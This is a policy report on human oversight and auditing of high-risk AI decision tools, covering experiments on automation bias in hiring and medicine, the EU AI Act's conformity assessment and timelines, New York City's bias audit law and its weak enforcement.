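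In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

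The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. On balance, their overrides led them to choose applicants who performed worse.

The advice still shifted their choices. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women, but this tendency disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, professionals ignored much of the advice but took on the AI's bias, favouring men and discriminating against Italians.

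Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they already preferred. The second conclusion needs qualifying because, in the researchers' own analysis, participants' preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. The overrides brought ordinary human bias back into the decision, but the AI did not amplify it.

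This experiment also shows that counting errors can miss discrimination. Following the generic AI every time would have been a good policy judged by performance alone, but it would have passed on all of the AI's preference for men. An employer that wants to know whether oversight prevents discrimination has to compare each group's success rate with and without review.

People followed the advice far more closely in an American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), led from the University of Washington. The study recruited 575 people online and obtained usable data from 528, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. Each read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three candidates. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The researchers had checked beforehand that these four were about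 equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and served to catch inattentive participants. Names and club memberships signalled race, and simulated AI recommendations favoured one group to varying degrees.

The researchers analysed 1,526 of these scenarios. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only White candidates for a high-status job, participants picked a White majority 90% of the time, and when it recommended only non-White candidates, they picked a non-White majority 91% of the time. When the AI's bias was milder, at the level the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendation rates. Even people who rated the advice as poor followed it somewhat.

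The 90% figure comes from the most extreme condition, and the design made it easy to reach. Because the candidates were equally good, participants had no better basis for choosing between them and lost nothing by accepting the advice. No single choice was an error, so the discrimination was visible only across many choices. But real shortlists often include applicants who are just as hard to tell apart, and a biased score could do the most unnoticed damage there.

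In both experiments, biased advice led to biased selections, even though a person made every decision. Neither study shows that recruiters in general obey AI or ignore it. The European participants were professionals with money at stake, and they knew in advance that one of the AIs could discriminate. The American participants were mostly lay people working under time pressure, and the researchers had hidden the purpose of the study from them.

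### How far the findings carry over to workplaces

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

Experiments could underestimate how well overseers catch errors. Participants usually use the tool for the first time, get no feedback and have no colleague to ask, whereas a recruiter who has used a tool for a year may have learned where it goes wrong. Some of the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment said afterwards that it was relevant to their work, but they objected to the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the AI's advice.

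Studies could also make overseers look better than they are. People concentrate when they know someone is studying them. Researchers also need enough errors to count, so they tend to use tools or cases that produce many. The AI in the knee trial was wrong about once in 11 readings. A recruiter whose tool errs once in 200 files may see no error all morning, and will probably check less carefully by the afternoon.

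The field evidence is thin and mostly older than today's AI. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collects several examples:

- In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff who used a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse managed to override many of its errors.
- Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.
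- Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

These cases include good oversight, automation bias and something like algorithm aversion, so the variety found in experiments also occurs outside the laboratory. The judges' overrides are the hardest to interpret, because nobody can observe whether a defendant whom the judge detained would have committed a crime if released. Some of the overrides may therefore have been right, though the racial gap is harder to defend. Employers similarly never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

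The experiments' general findings probably hold in other settings, where people will miss some errors, introduce others through their own judgement, and be influenced by advice more than they realise. The percentages vary widely even between experiments, so they cannot be applied elsewhere. A vendor that cites the knee trial as evidence that recruiters will catch its tool's errors has as weak an argument as a critic who says recruiters will follow the tool 90% of the time.

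### The case against oversight policies

Green makes the best-known argument that oversight requirements can do harm, starting from a survey of 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Human discretion relies on overrides, which often make decisions worse. Meaningful input requires people to understand the system and not depend on it, but explanations often increase misplaced trust, and automation bias persists even after training.

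Green also argues that when human oversight fails, policies requiring it still reassure the public and let agencies adopt tools that would otherwise face more resistance. When something goes wrong, these policies also let the agency and the vendor blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016) is Green's main example of false reassurance. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because judges have no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about its errors and biases remain.

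Green illustrates the shift of blame with a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The vendors and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief called the investigation "sloppy". Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, even excellent oversight is not enough. If the system produced 1,000 matches, 960 would be wrong, and officers who caught 90% of those and never rejected a right one would still act on 96 wrong matches and only 40 right ones. The people who chose the system had far more influence over that outcome than the officer who checked the match.

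This part of the argument is convincing, and its arithmetic applies more generally. Human review of a very poor tool reduces errors but leaves far too many, while review of a very good tool can easily add more errors than it removes. Reviewing individual outputs helps most when the tool's quality is between these extremes, and only if overseers are sufficiently better than chance at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

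Green's first step is open to more doubt. People can be unreliable at catching errors without making things worse. A catch rate of 40% is unreliable, but it still helps if false overrides are rare enough. The knee trial, published after Green's article, shows that trained people can clear the threshold easily, and Green's own evidence includes the staff in Allegheny County. Green also shows that courts and agencies cite human discretion to defend their tools, but it is harder to show that they would have given up the tools without it. *Loomis* comes closest to showing this, because the court made discretion a condition of using the tool.

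The AI Act avoids part of the problem, at least on paper, because human oversight adds to its other requirements rather than replacing them. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or limits how often they may override correct outputs, so a provider could describe its oversight measures in detail without showing that they work.

Green would keep human oversight but put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. This process would be slow and fits public authorities better than private employers, but the demand for evidence could apply to both.

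*Humanwashing* criticises the related practice of using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without saying what the person does or whether it has any effect. The article names this practice by analogy with "greenwashing". Companies have a legal motive for it, since adding a person can take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The article does not measure how common the practice is, and its evidence is mostly about how people use the phrase. Still, its practical advice to ask what effect the person has on decisions, and what evidence there is for that effect, is sound.

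### What helps overseers catch errors

There is plenty of advice on improving oversight, but much of it is untested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an overview of existing reviews, found that the reviews mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well those remedies work. Individual experiments have tested some remedies, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

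Training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it, according to Green. Before the knee trial, researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. The clinicians still made more mistakes in those cases. In the American hiring experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they read any CVs. This seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

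The AI Act relies on overseers being able to interpret the output, but explanations have also not reliably helped them catch errors. In the study that RSNA reported, physicians given local explanations trusted the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

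Having the overseer record a decision before seeing the AI's output looks more promising, because the AI cannot influence that decision. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. In the knee trial, a clinician working alone disagreed with the AI in roughly 18% of readings, and both were wrong in only about 2%. If a second expert could settle every disagreement correctly, accuracy would reach about 98%, compared with 96.4% when clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. No expert would settle them all correctly, and a hospital would have to read nearly a fifth of its scans again. The method also removes most of the time savings that make AI attractive.

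There are strong reasons to limit reviewers' workload, but little research has tested such limits directly. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people verified the AI's output. Reading 10,000 files takes 167 hours at one minute each and 833 hours at five minutes each. An employer that wants careful checks therefore has to pay for many more hours or send its reviewers fewer files.

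Sending reviewers fewer files can also improve the results. Suppose the tool in the worked example can mark the 1,000 decisions it is least sure of, and these include 300 of its 500 errors. If reviewers checked only those files, with the same override rates as before, they would correct 120 errors and add 21, reducing the total to 401. The reviewers added more errors than they corrected when they checked every file, but they help here because the marked files contain only 2.3 right outputs for each wrong one. At five minutes a file, the work would take about 83 hours.

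A related method is to hide the AI's output where it is most likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee trial simulated this by withholding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated that the AI would mislead clinicians 41.7% less often and correct them only 3.2% less often, though total mistakes would fall by 8.6%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that hiding doubtful outputs helped more when the person was a better judge than the AI, and that showing everything was preferable when the AI was better.

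Seeded errors are files in which the AI system's output is known to be wrong, which an employer slips into the reviewers' queue. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of baggage. The method may keep reviewers alert, but its main advantage is that it measures the share of errors they catch, which the employer otherwise cannot see. The files should describe invented applicants so that a missed error harms nobody.

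Such a test needs many files. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate probably lies between 30% and 50%. Measuring the false override rate takes an even larger sample because the rate is so low. If reviewers wrongly override 30 of 1,000 correct decisions, the true rate probably lies between about 2% and 4%. The break-even rate in the worked example was 2.1%, so even this test would not quite settle whether the review helps. A large vendor could pool results from many customers, but a small employer could hardly run a useful test alone.

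EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends clear guidelines on when to override the AI, feedback to overseers on their performance and possible biases, and regular monitoring of outcomes. Monitoring seems the most important for detecting discrimination, since a pattern like the one in the American experiment is not visible in any single file.

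### Dignity and accountability

Oversight may be worth having even if it does not reduce errors, and Green reviews the reasons philosophers and lawyers give for this. One is that some decisions involve ethical judgement about a person's particular circumstances, so justice requires a human to make them. Many people also find it dehumanising when a machine evaluates them. Someone who has lost a job or a benefit may want to put their case to a person who can understand it, answer for the decision and change it.

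None of this depends on how often reviewers catch errors. In the worked example, human review added 85 errors in 10,000 decisions, and a society could reasonably accept that for some decisions, such as whether to take a child into care. The added errors would be harder to justify in reading scans, where most patients presumably care more about the right diagnosis than about who made it.

However, the argument from dignity supports only some kinds of oversight. Routine approval gives applicants no individual attention. If dignity is the aim, an employer would do better to offer a real hearing to everyone who contests a decision than to have someone sign off on every file. But this would miss the many people who don't know they can complain, or who lack the time and confidence to do it.

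People who feel accountable for their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias, according to the radiology researcher Thomas Dratsch, whose views RSNA reported in 2023. But Gaube and colleagues warn against giving overseers responsibility without the means to prevent harm. According to *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, a clinician needs knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge an AI system. The hospital is responsible for providing most of these. If it allows a radiologist 30 seconds for each scan and the radiologist misses the AI's error, the managers who set that pace should also be held accountable.

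## What counts as an audit of a high-risk system

Laws on high-risk AI require checks on the system and the organisation that built it, as well as oversight by the people who use it. People call many of these checks audits, from a vendor reviewing its own paperwork to an official demanding the vendor's training data. Under the AI Act, the vendor of a CV-screening tool carries out the main check itself. New York City has required yearly independent audits of similar tools since July 2023, and its experience suggests that hiring an outside auditor does not guarantee a thorough check.

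### Who does the checking

A provider that assesses its own system is in the best position to find faults because it has the training data, the code, the records of failed tests and the engineers who made the design choices. But it also loses money if it concludes that the system isn't ready. When the law requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, a provider can easily set that level at whatever its system already achieves. Fines and recalls give it a reason to be stricter only if it expects someone to check its assessment.

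An outside assessor paid by the provider has less at stake in the sale than the provider does and has seen other companies' systems. But it mostly sees what its client shows it, and a client who finds it too strict can hire another assessor next time. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German assessor, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The company hid the silicone from the inspectors. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the *Schmitt* case (C-219/15) that such assessors had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU's newer rules on medical devices require unannounced visits.

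A public authority can compel answers and does not depend on the provider's fees. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can obtain a provider's documentation and data sets and, as a last resort, its source code. But they have too few inspectors for the number of products they oversee, and they usually investigate after a product has been sold, often because of a complaint or an accident. An agency with a tight budget also has little reason to look for violations that nobody has reported.

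### The vendor's procedures, file and logs

The AI Act's checks begin inside the provider's organisation. Article 17, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lists 13 subjects that the provider's quality management system must cover. They include how the provider tests the system and how often, how it handles data, and which managers are responsible for what. Smaller firms can use simpler procedures. Banks can rely on the governance rules they already follow, except for risk management, monitoring after the sale and incident reporting.

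Good procedures are only indirect evidence of a good product. A vendor could test its CV-screening tool every month, as its manual prescribes, on data that include hardly any applicants over 50.

The technical documentation is more informative because it concerns the system itself. It must describe the system's design, data and test results, and include an assessment of the human oversight measures needed. Small and mid-sized firms may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The public does not see this documentation, but an authority can request it.

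The provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. An applicant who learns of possible discrimination a year after being rejected may find that both have deleted the relevant logs, unless another law set a longer period.

### Who assesses conformity

Article 43 sets out who carries out the conformity assessment that every high-risk system needs before the sale.

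For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, the provider must use internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity. No outside body takes part, so the vendor of the CV tool assesses itself, as do vendors of tools that score borrowers, mark exams or help judges.

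Only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. These systems cover remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive characteristics. A provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, it must use a notified body.

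Most of the standards are still missing, so a biometrics provider that had to comply today would generally need an outside assessment. Once the standards are complete, the provider could apply them and assess itself instead. Completing the standards could therefore reduce outside scrutiny of biometrics, the only area of Annex III subject to it.

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for access to the training data and run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not sell consultancy on the systems it assesses. The national authority that designated it can suspend it, and the Commission can investigate its competence. However, the provider chooses the notified body, except when a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities,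 or for EU institutions. In those cases a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place, so a public authority assesses the system before it enters use.

AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law. The bodies that already assess those products also check whether they meet the AI requirements. An outside assessor therefore normally examines a surgical robot's AI, but not hiring software.

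If the provider later makes a substantial modification, it must repeat the assessment. Changes that it planned and described in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

### Registration, monitoring and incident reports

The next step is registration in the EU database under Article 49. Most of the database is public, but entries for law enforcement and migration are in a restricted section, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Public authorities that use high-risk systems must register too, and may not use an Annex III system that they find missing from the database. The database lets researchers and journalists see which systems are on the market, but registration doesn't involve testing them.

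After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. For the CV tool, the vendor might track each group's scores across all the employers that use it. This could reveal a bias that no single employer has enough applicants to detect. But the employers hold much of the evidence, such as whom they interviewed and hired, and they have little reason to volunteer that their hiring may have been discriminatory.

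Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened as soon as the provider has established a link between the incident and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows at most 15 days from when the provider learns of the incident, reduced to 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

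These deadlines work best for events that people notice, such as a robot injuring someone, where there is a clear time, place and victim. Discrimination by a ranking tool seldom comes to light through a single case, so the vendor may never learn of anything it must report.

### The deployer's assessment of fundamental rights

The checks above concern the provider. Article 27 also requires public bodies and certain private deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system.

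A city council that bought the CV tool would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they might suffer. It would also have to describe how it will carry out human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form.

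The council does not need the authority's approval to proceed, so this too is self-assessment. In similar cases, it can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the provider. That saves work, but could defeat the purpose if the provider's assessment contains little about the council's own applicants and staff. The duty may be valuable mainly because an official has to think about these questions before the tool is in use, when it is still easy to reject the tool.

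### New York City's bias audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring systems. The city's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

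New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations in which the city considers a tool to do this: the employer relies only on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that it needs no audit, although the same tool would remain high-risk under the AI Act.

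The audit must be independent, and it centres on a figure called the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each sex, race or ethnicity category that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the category with the highest rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool advances 300 men and 240 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 24 / 30, or 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a traditional warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, it also creates no duty to act on a disparity, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

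For tools that give scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 550 of the men and 450 of the women score above it. The ratio is 450 / 550, or about 0.82, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But recruiters mostly read the top of the list. If the 100 highest scorers included 80 men and 20 women, the ratio among them would be 20 / 80, or 0.25. An auditor could meet the legal minimum without calculating the ratio for the top scorers.

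Combining different jobs can also hide a disparity. In this invented example, the tool favours men for one job and women for another:

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.50, for women |
| Care worker | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.50, for men |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.00 |

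The combined figure is perfect even though the tool treats one sex twice as favourably as the other in each job. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

The impact ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks suitable people. Software that advanced applicants at random would score close to 1.00 in a large enough sample. The required categories are only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can omit age and disability.

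### How employers and the city applied the law

Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

Those figures do not measure the rate of violations. Some employers without a report may have used no such tool, some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, and some may have violated the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, because each employer judges for itself whether it is covered. The law may even discourage disclosure, because an employer that decides it is not covered avoids publishing a poor impact ratio that rejected applicants could use as evidence against it.

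In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

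The auditors also phoned the city's hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received only two complaints about such tools during the period, a number that Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) also reports. Two complaints are little evidence that employers were complying, since most of the test calls never reached the department.

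Researchers and campaigners had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits, so the sample was not random and the companies were probably among the more conscientious employers. Even among these companies, the Comptroller's staff doubted the quality of the audits, their data and methods, and the independence of the auditors. The findings are potential violations that the city has not confirmed, and they do not show how employers that published no audits behave.

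The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints and seek technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Those refusals matter because most rejected applicants have no way of knowing that a missing audit affected them.

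There have been signs of change in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, says the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within the department to handle complaints, according to an AI-assisted Hoodline article. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect the city's own employees, but leaves private employers' audit duties unchanged.

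The city has had similar trouble checking its own AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that another audit by the Comptroller criticised the city for relying on voluntary risk assessments and on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

Connecticut borrowed from the New York law but left out its audit requirement. Its new rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027, centre on notices to applicants and employees, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Employers can still benefit from testing their tools, because courts may consider evidence of testing in discrimination cases, but the rules do not prescribe a particular calculation.

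### Yearly audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must pay an auditor to check whether they comply with their duties under the DSA, such as assessing the risks their services create and handling users' complaints.

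The article is meant to limit the auditor's dependence on the client. An auditor may not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not charge a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises. The auditor then issues a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform must later publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

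| Check | Who carries it out | When | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control | The provider | Before the sale and after a substantial modification | A database entry, for most systems |
| AI Act, notified body | Usually an outside body the provider chooses and pays | The same, with periodic follow-up | A database entry, for most systems |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Every year | A summary of the results |
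| DSA, Article 37 | An independent auditor the platform chooses and pays | Every year | The report, without confidential parts |

The DSA audit goes further than New York's because it covers how the organisation behaves, not only a ratio calculated from a tool's output, and because a bad result obliges the platform to respond. But it suits a few very large companies, and a start-up selling a CV tool could not easily afford it. The platforms, too, choose and pay their own auditors.

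### Is self-assessment too weak?

Critics of internal control have a good case when it comes to the CV tool. The provider interprets vague requirements, decides which tests are relevant and judges its own results, and no outsider has to read the file before the tool is sold. The product-safety model also depends on people noticing when a product fails, but a rejected applicant sees neither their score nor how the tool treated anyone else. If an authority seldom asks for files, a careless vendor can display the same CE marking as a thorough one.

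The risk of punishment makes up for some of this. Under the 2024 text, a provider that breaches its duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Investigators can also hold the provider to its signed declaration and the file it must keep for ten years. But a large fine deters only if there is some chance of detection, and that chance can be small. New York's inspectors missed most of the potential problems in documents that employers had already published, whereas authorities under the AI Act would have to request the files first.

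Supporters of self-assessment reply that there are too few qualified outside assessors. EU legislators gave a similar reason in 2024 when they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers' experience was mainly in product safety. Capacity was still lacking two years later. The recitals to the EU's Digital Omnibus list late national frameworks for conformity assessment as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The bodies that already assess regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. If every hiring and credit tool also needed their approval, vendors could wait months, and small vendors would struggle most with the fees.

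Outside assessors also need definite standards to assess against. New York's rules prescribe a formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that they leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software for these audits, still report problems with data reliability, demographic categories and metrics. Without settled standards, an outside body's certificate might mainly show that the provider found an agreeable assessor, yet give customers more confidence than the provider's own declaration would.

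The shortage of assessors and standards is a better reason to phase in outside assessment slowly than to exempt systems from it permanently. Article 43 of the Act's 2024 text seems to reflect this, since it lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. But if authorities rarely inspect self-assessed systems, the Commission will have little evidence of how well internal control works. Inspecting a random sample of vendors' files would provide that evidence and require far fewer experts than certifying every tool.

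### Whether audits test the human overseer

Most of these checks examine only the software or the paperwork. In a conformity assessment, the vendor must show that the CV tool's design lets people oversee it. The vendor might watch a few recruiters use the screen and confirm that they can override a score, but it cannot test future customers' recruiters, who will differ in training, workload and authority. The fundamental rights assessment covers a particular deployer, but it requires only a description of the oversight measures. A council could accurately report that two trained officers review every shortlist without knowing whether they ever catch an error.

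The logs could help, but the Act specifies their contents only loosely. For remote biometric identification, they must identify the people who verified a match. For a CV tool, they must record events relevant to risks and monitoring, but the Act does not expressly require them to show when a recruiter opened a file, how long the review took or whether the recruiter changed the result. If a vendor leaves these details out, it is hard to calculate how often overseers correct errors or introduce new ones.

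New York's law is unclear about how much of the hiring process an audit must cover. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the audit could cover the tool alone, the entire decision-making process around it or some part of that process. This choice can greatly change the result. A tool that advances 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women has an impact ratio of 0.80. If recruiters then choose 100 of those men and 60 of those women for interview, the overall selection rates become 10% and 6%, and the ratio falls to 0.60. An audit of the tool alone would miss the disparity that the recruiters added, and it would also miss any correction by recruiters who noticed the tool's bias.

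An employer could calculate both ratios from ordinary hiring records if it knows the applicants' sex and ethnicity. Comparing them would show whether human review widens or narrows the gap between groups, but not whether the recruiters chose the best candidates. An auditor would need cases with known answers, such as seeded errors, to measure that.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to auditing the people who oversee a system, because a platform usually runs its own moderation system and employs or contracts the staff who supervise it. When a user contests the removal of a post, Article 20 requires the platform to decide under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not solely by automated means. The yearly audit covers that duty, so the auditor has to examine what the staff do. But Article 20 sets no minimum for how many of the software's wrong removals the staff must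 reverse.

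## How long the rules take to apply and what is deployed meanwhile

The AI Act will require vendors to put CV-screening tools through a conformity assessment, and Article 26 will require employers who use them to appoint human overseers, but neither duty applies until 2 December 2027. That is more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the Act, and some employers will have used such tools for a decade by then. This delay is an example of regulatory lag, the time between a technology's deployment and the date when rules made for it are binding and authorities enforce them.

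### Four intervals

Regulatory lag has four parts, and a legislature can be quick in one and slow in another:

- from deployment to the formal proposal of a law
- from the proposal to the law's entry into force
- from entry into force to the date of application, the day from which a duty binds
- from the date of application to the first enforcement.

The first interval is the hardest to measure, because high-risk AI has no single launch date. Lenders have used statistical credit scores for more than half a century, though many older scores may be too simple to count as AI under the Act. By 2017, Unilever was screening graduate applicants with algorithmically scored games and video interviews. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, so the first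 interval lasted at least four years for hiring tools.

The next two intervals have exact dates. The table compares them with those of the GDPR.

| Law | Proposal to entry into force | Entry into force to application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed uses such as hiring, as planned in 2024 | 39 months | 24 months | 63 months |
| AI Act, the same uses, after the postponement | 39 months | 40 months | 79 months |
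| AI Act, AI in regulated products, after the postponement | 39 months | 48 months | 87 months |
| GDPR | 52 months | 24 months | 76 months |

The AI Act's hiring rules were originally planned to take about a year less than the GDPR did to go from proposal to application, but they will now take three months longer.

The time between the rules applying and the first large fine is still unknown. The GDPR applied from 25 May 2018, and the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million under it eight months later. At that pace, the first large fine for a hiring tool would come in August 2028. It may take longer, since New York City's inspectors found only one problem in the first two years of enforcing the city's bias audit law.

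### What applies when

The AI Act's duties start on different dates. The table combines the timeline in the European Parliament's research note with the dates in the amending law.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, and rules on national authorities, notified bodies and most penalties |
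| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, including one on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

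### How the high-risk duties slipped

The delay began with the harmonised standards, which specify in technical detail what a vendor has to build. The Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of April 2025. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and they missed the new deadline as well.

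That October the standards bodies adopted emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the bodies also paused new projects the Commission had not requested and allowed a draft to skip the final formal vote if national members had supported it in the public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment.

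Skipping the vote saves time but removes a chance to object to a text that will largely define what the law requires in practice. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

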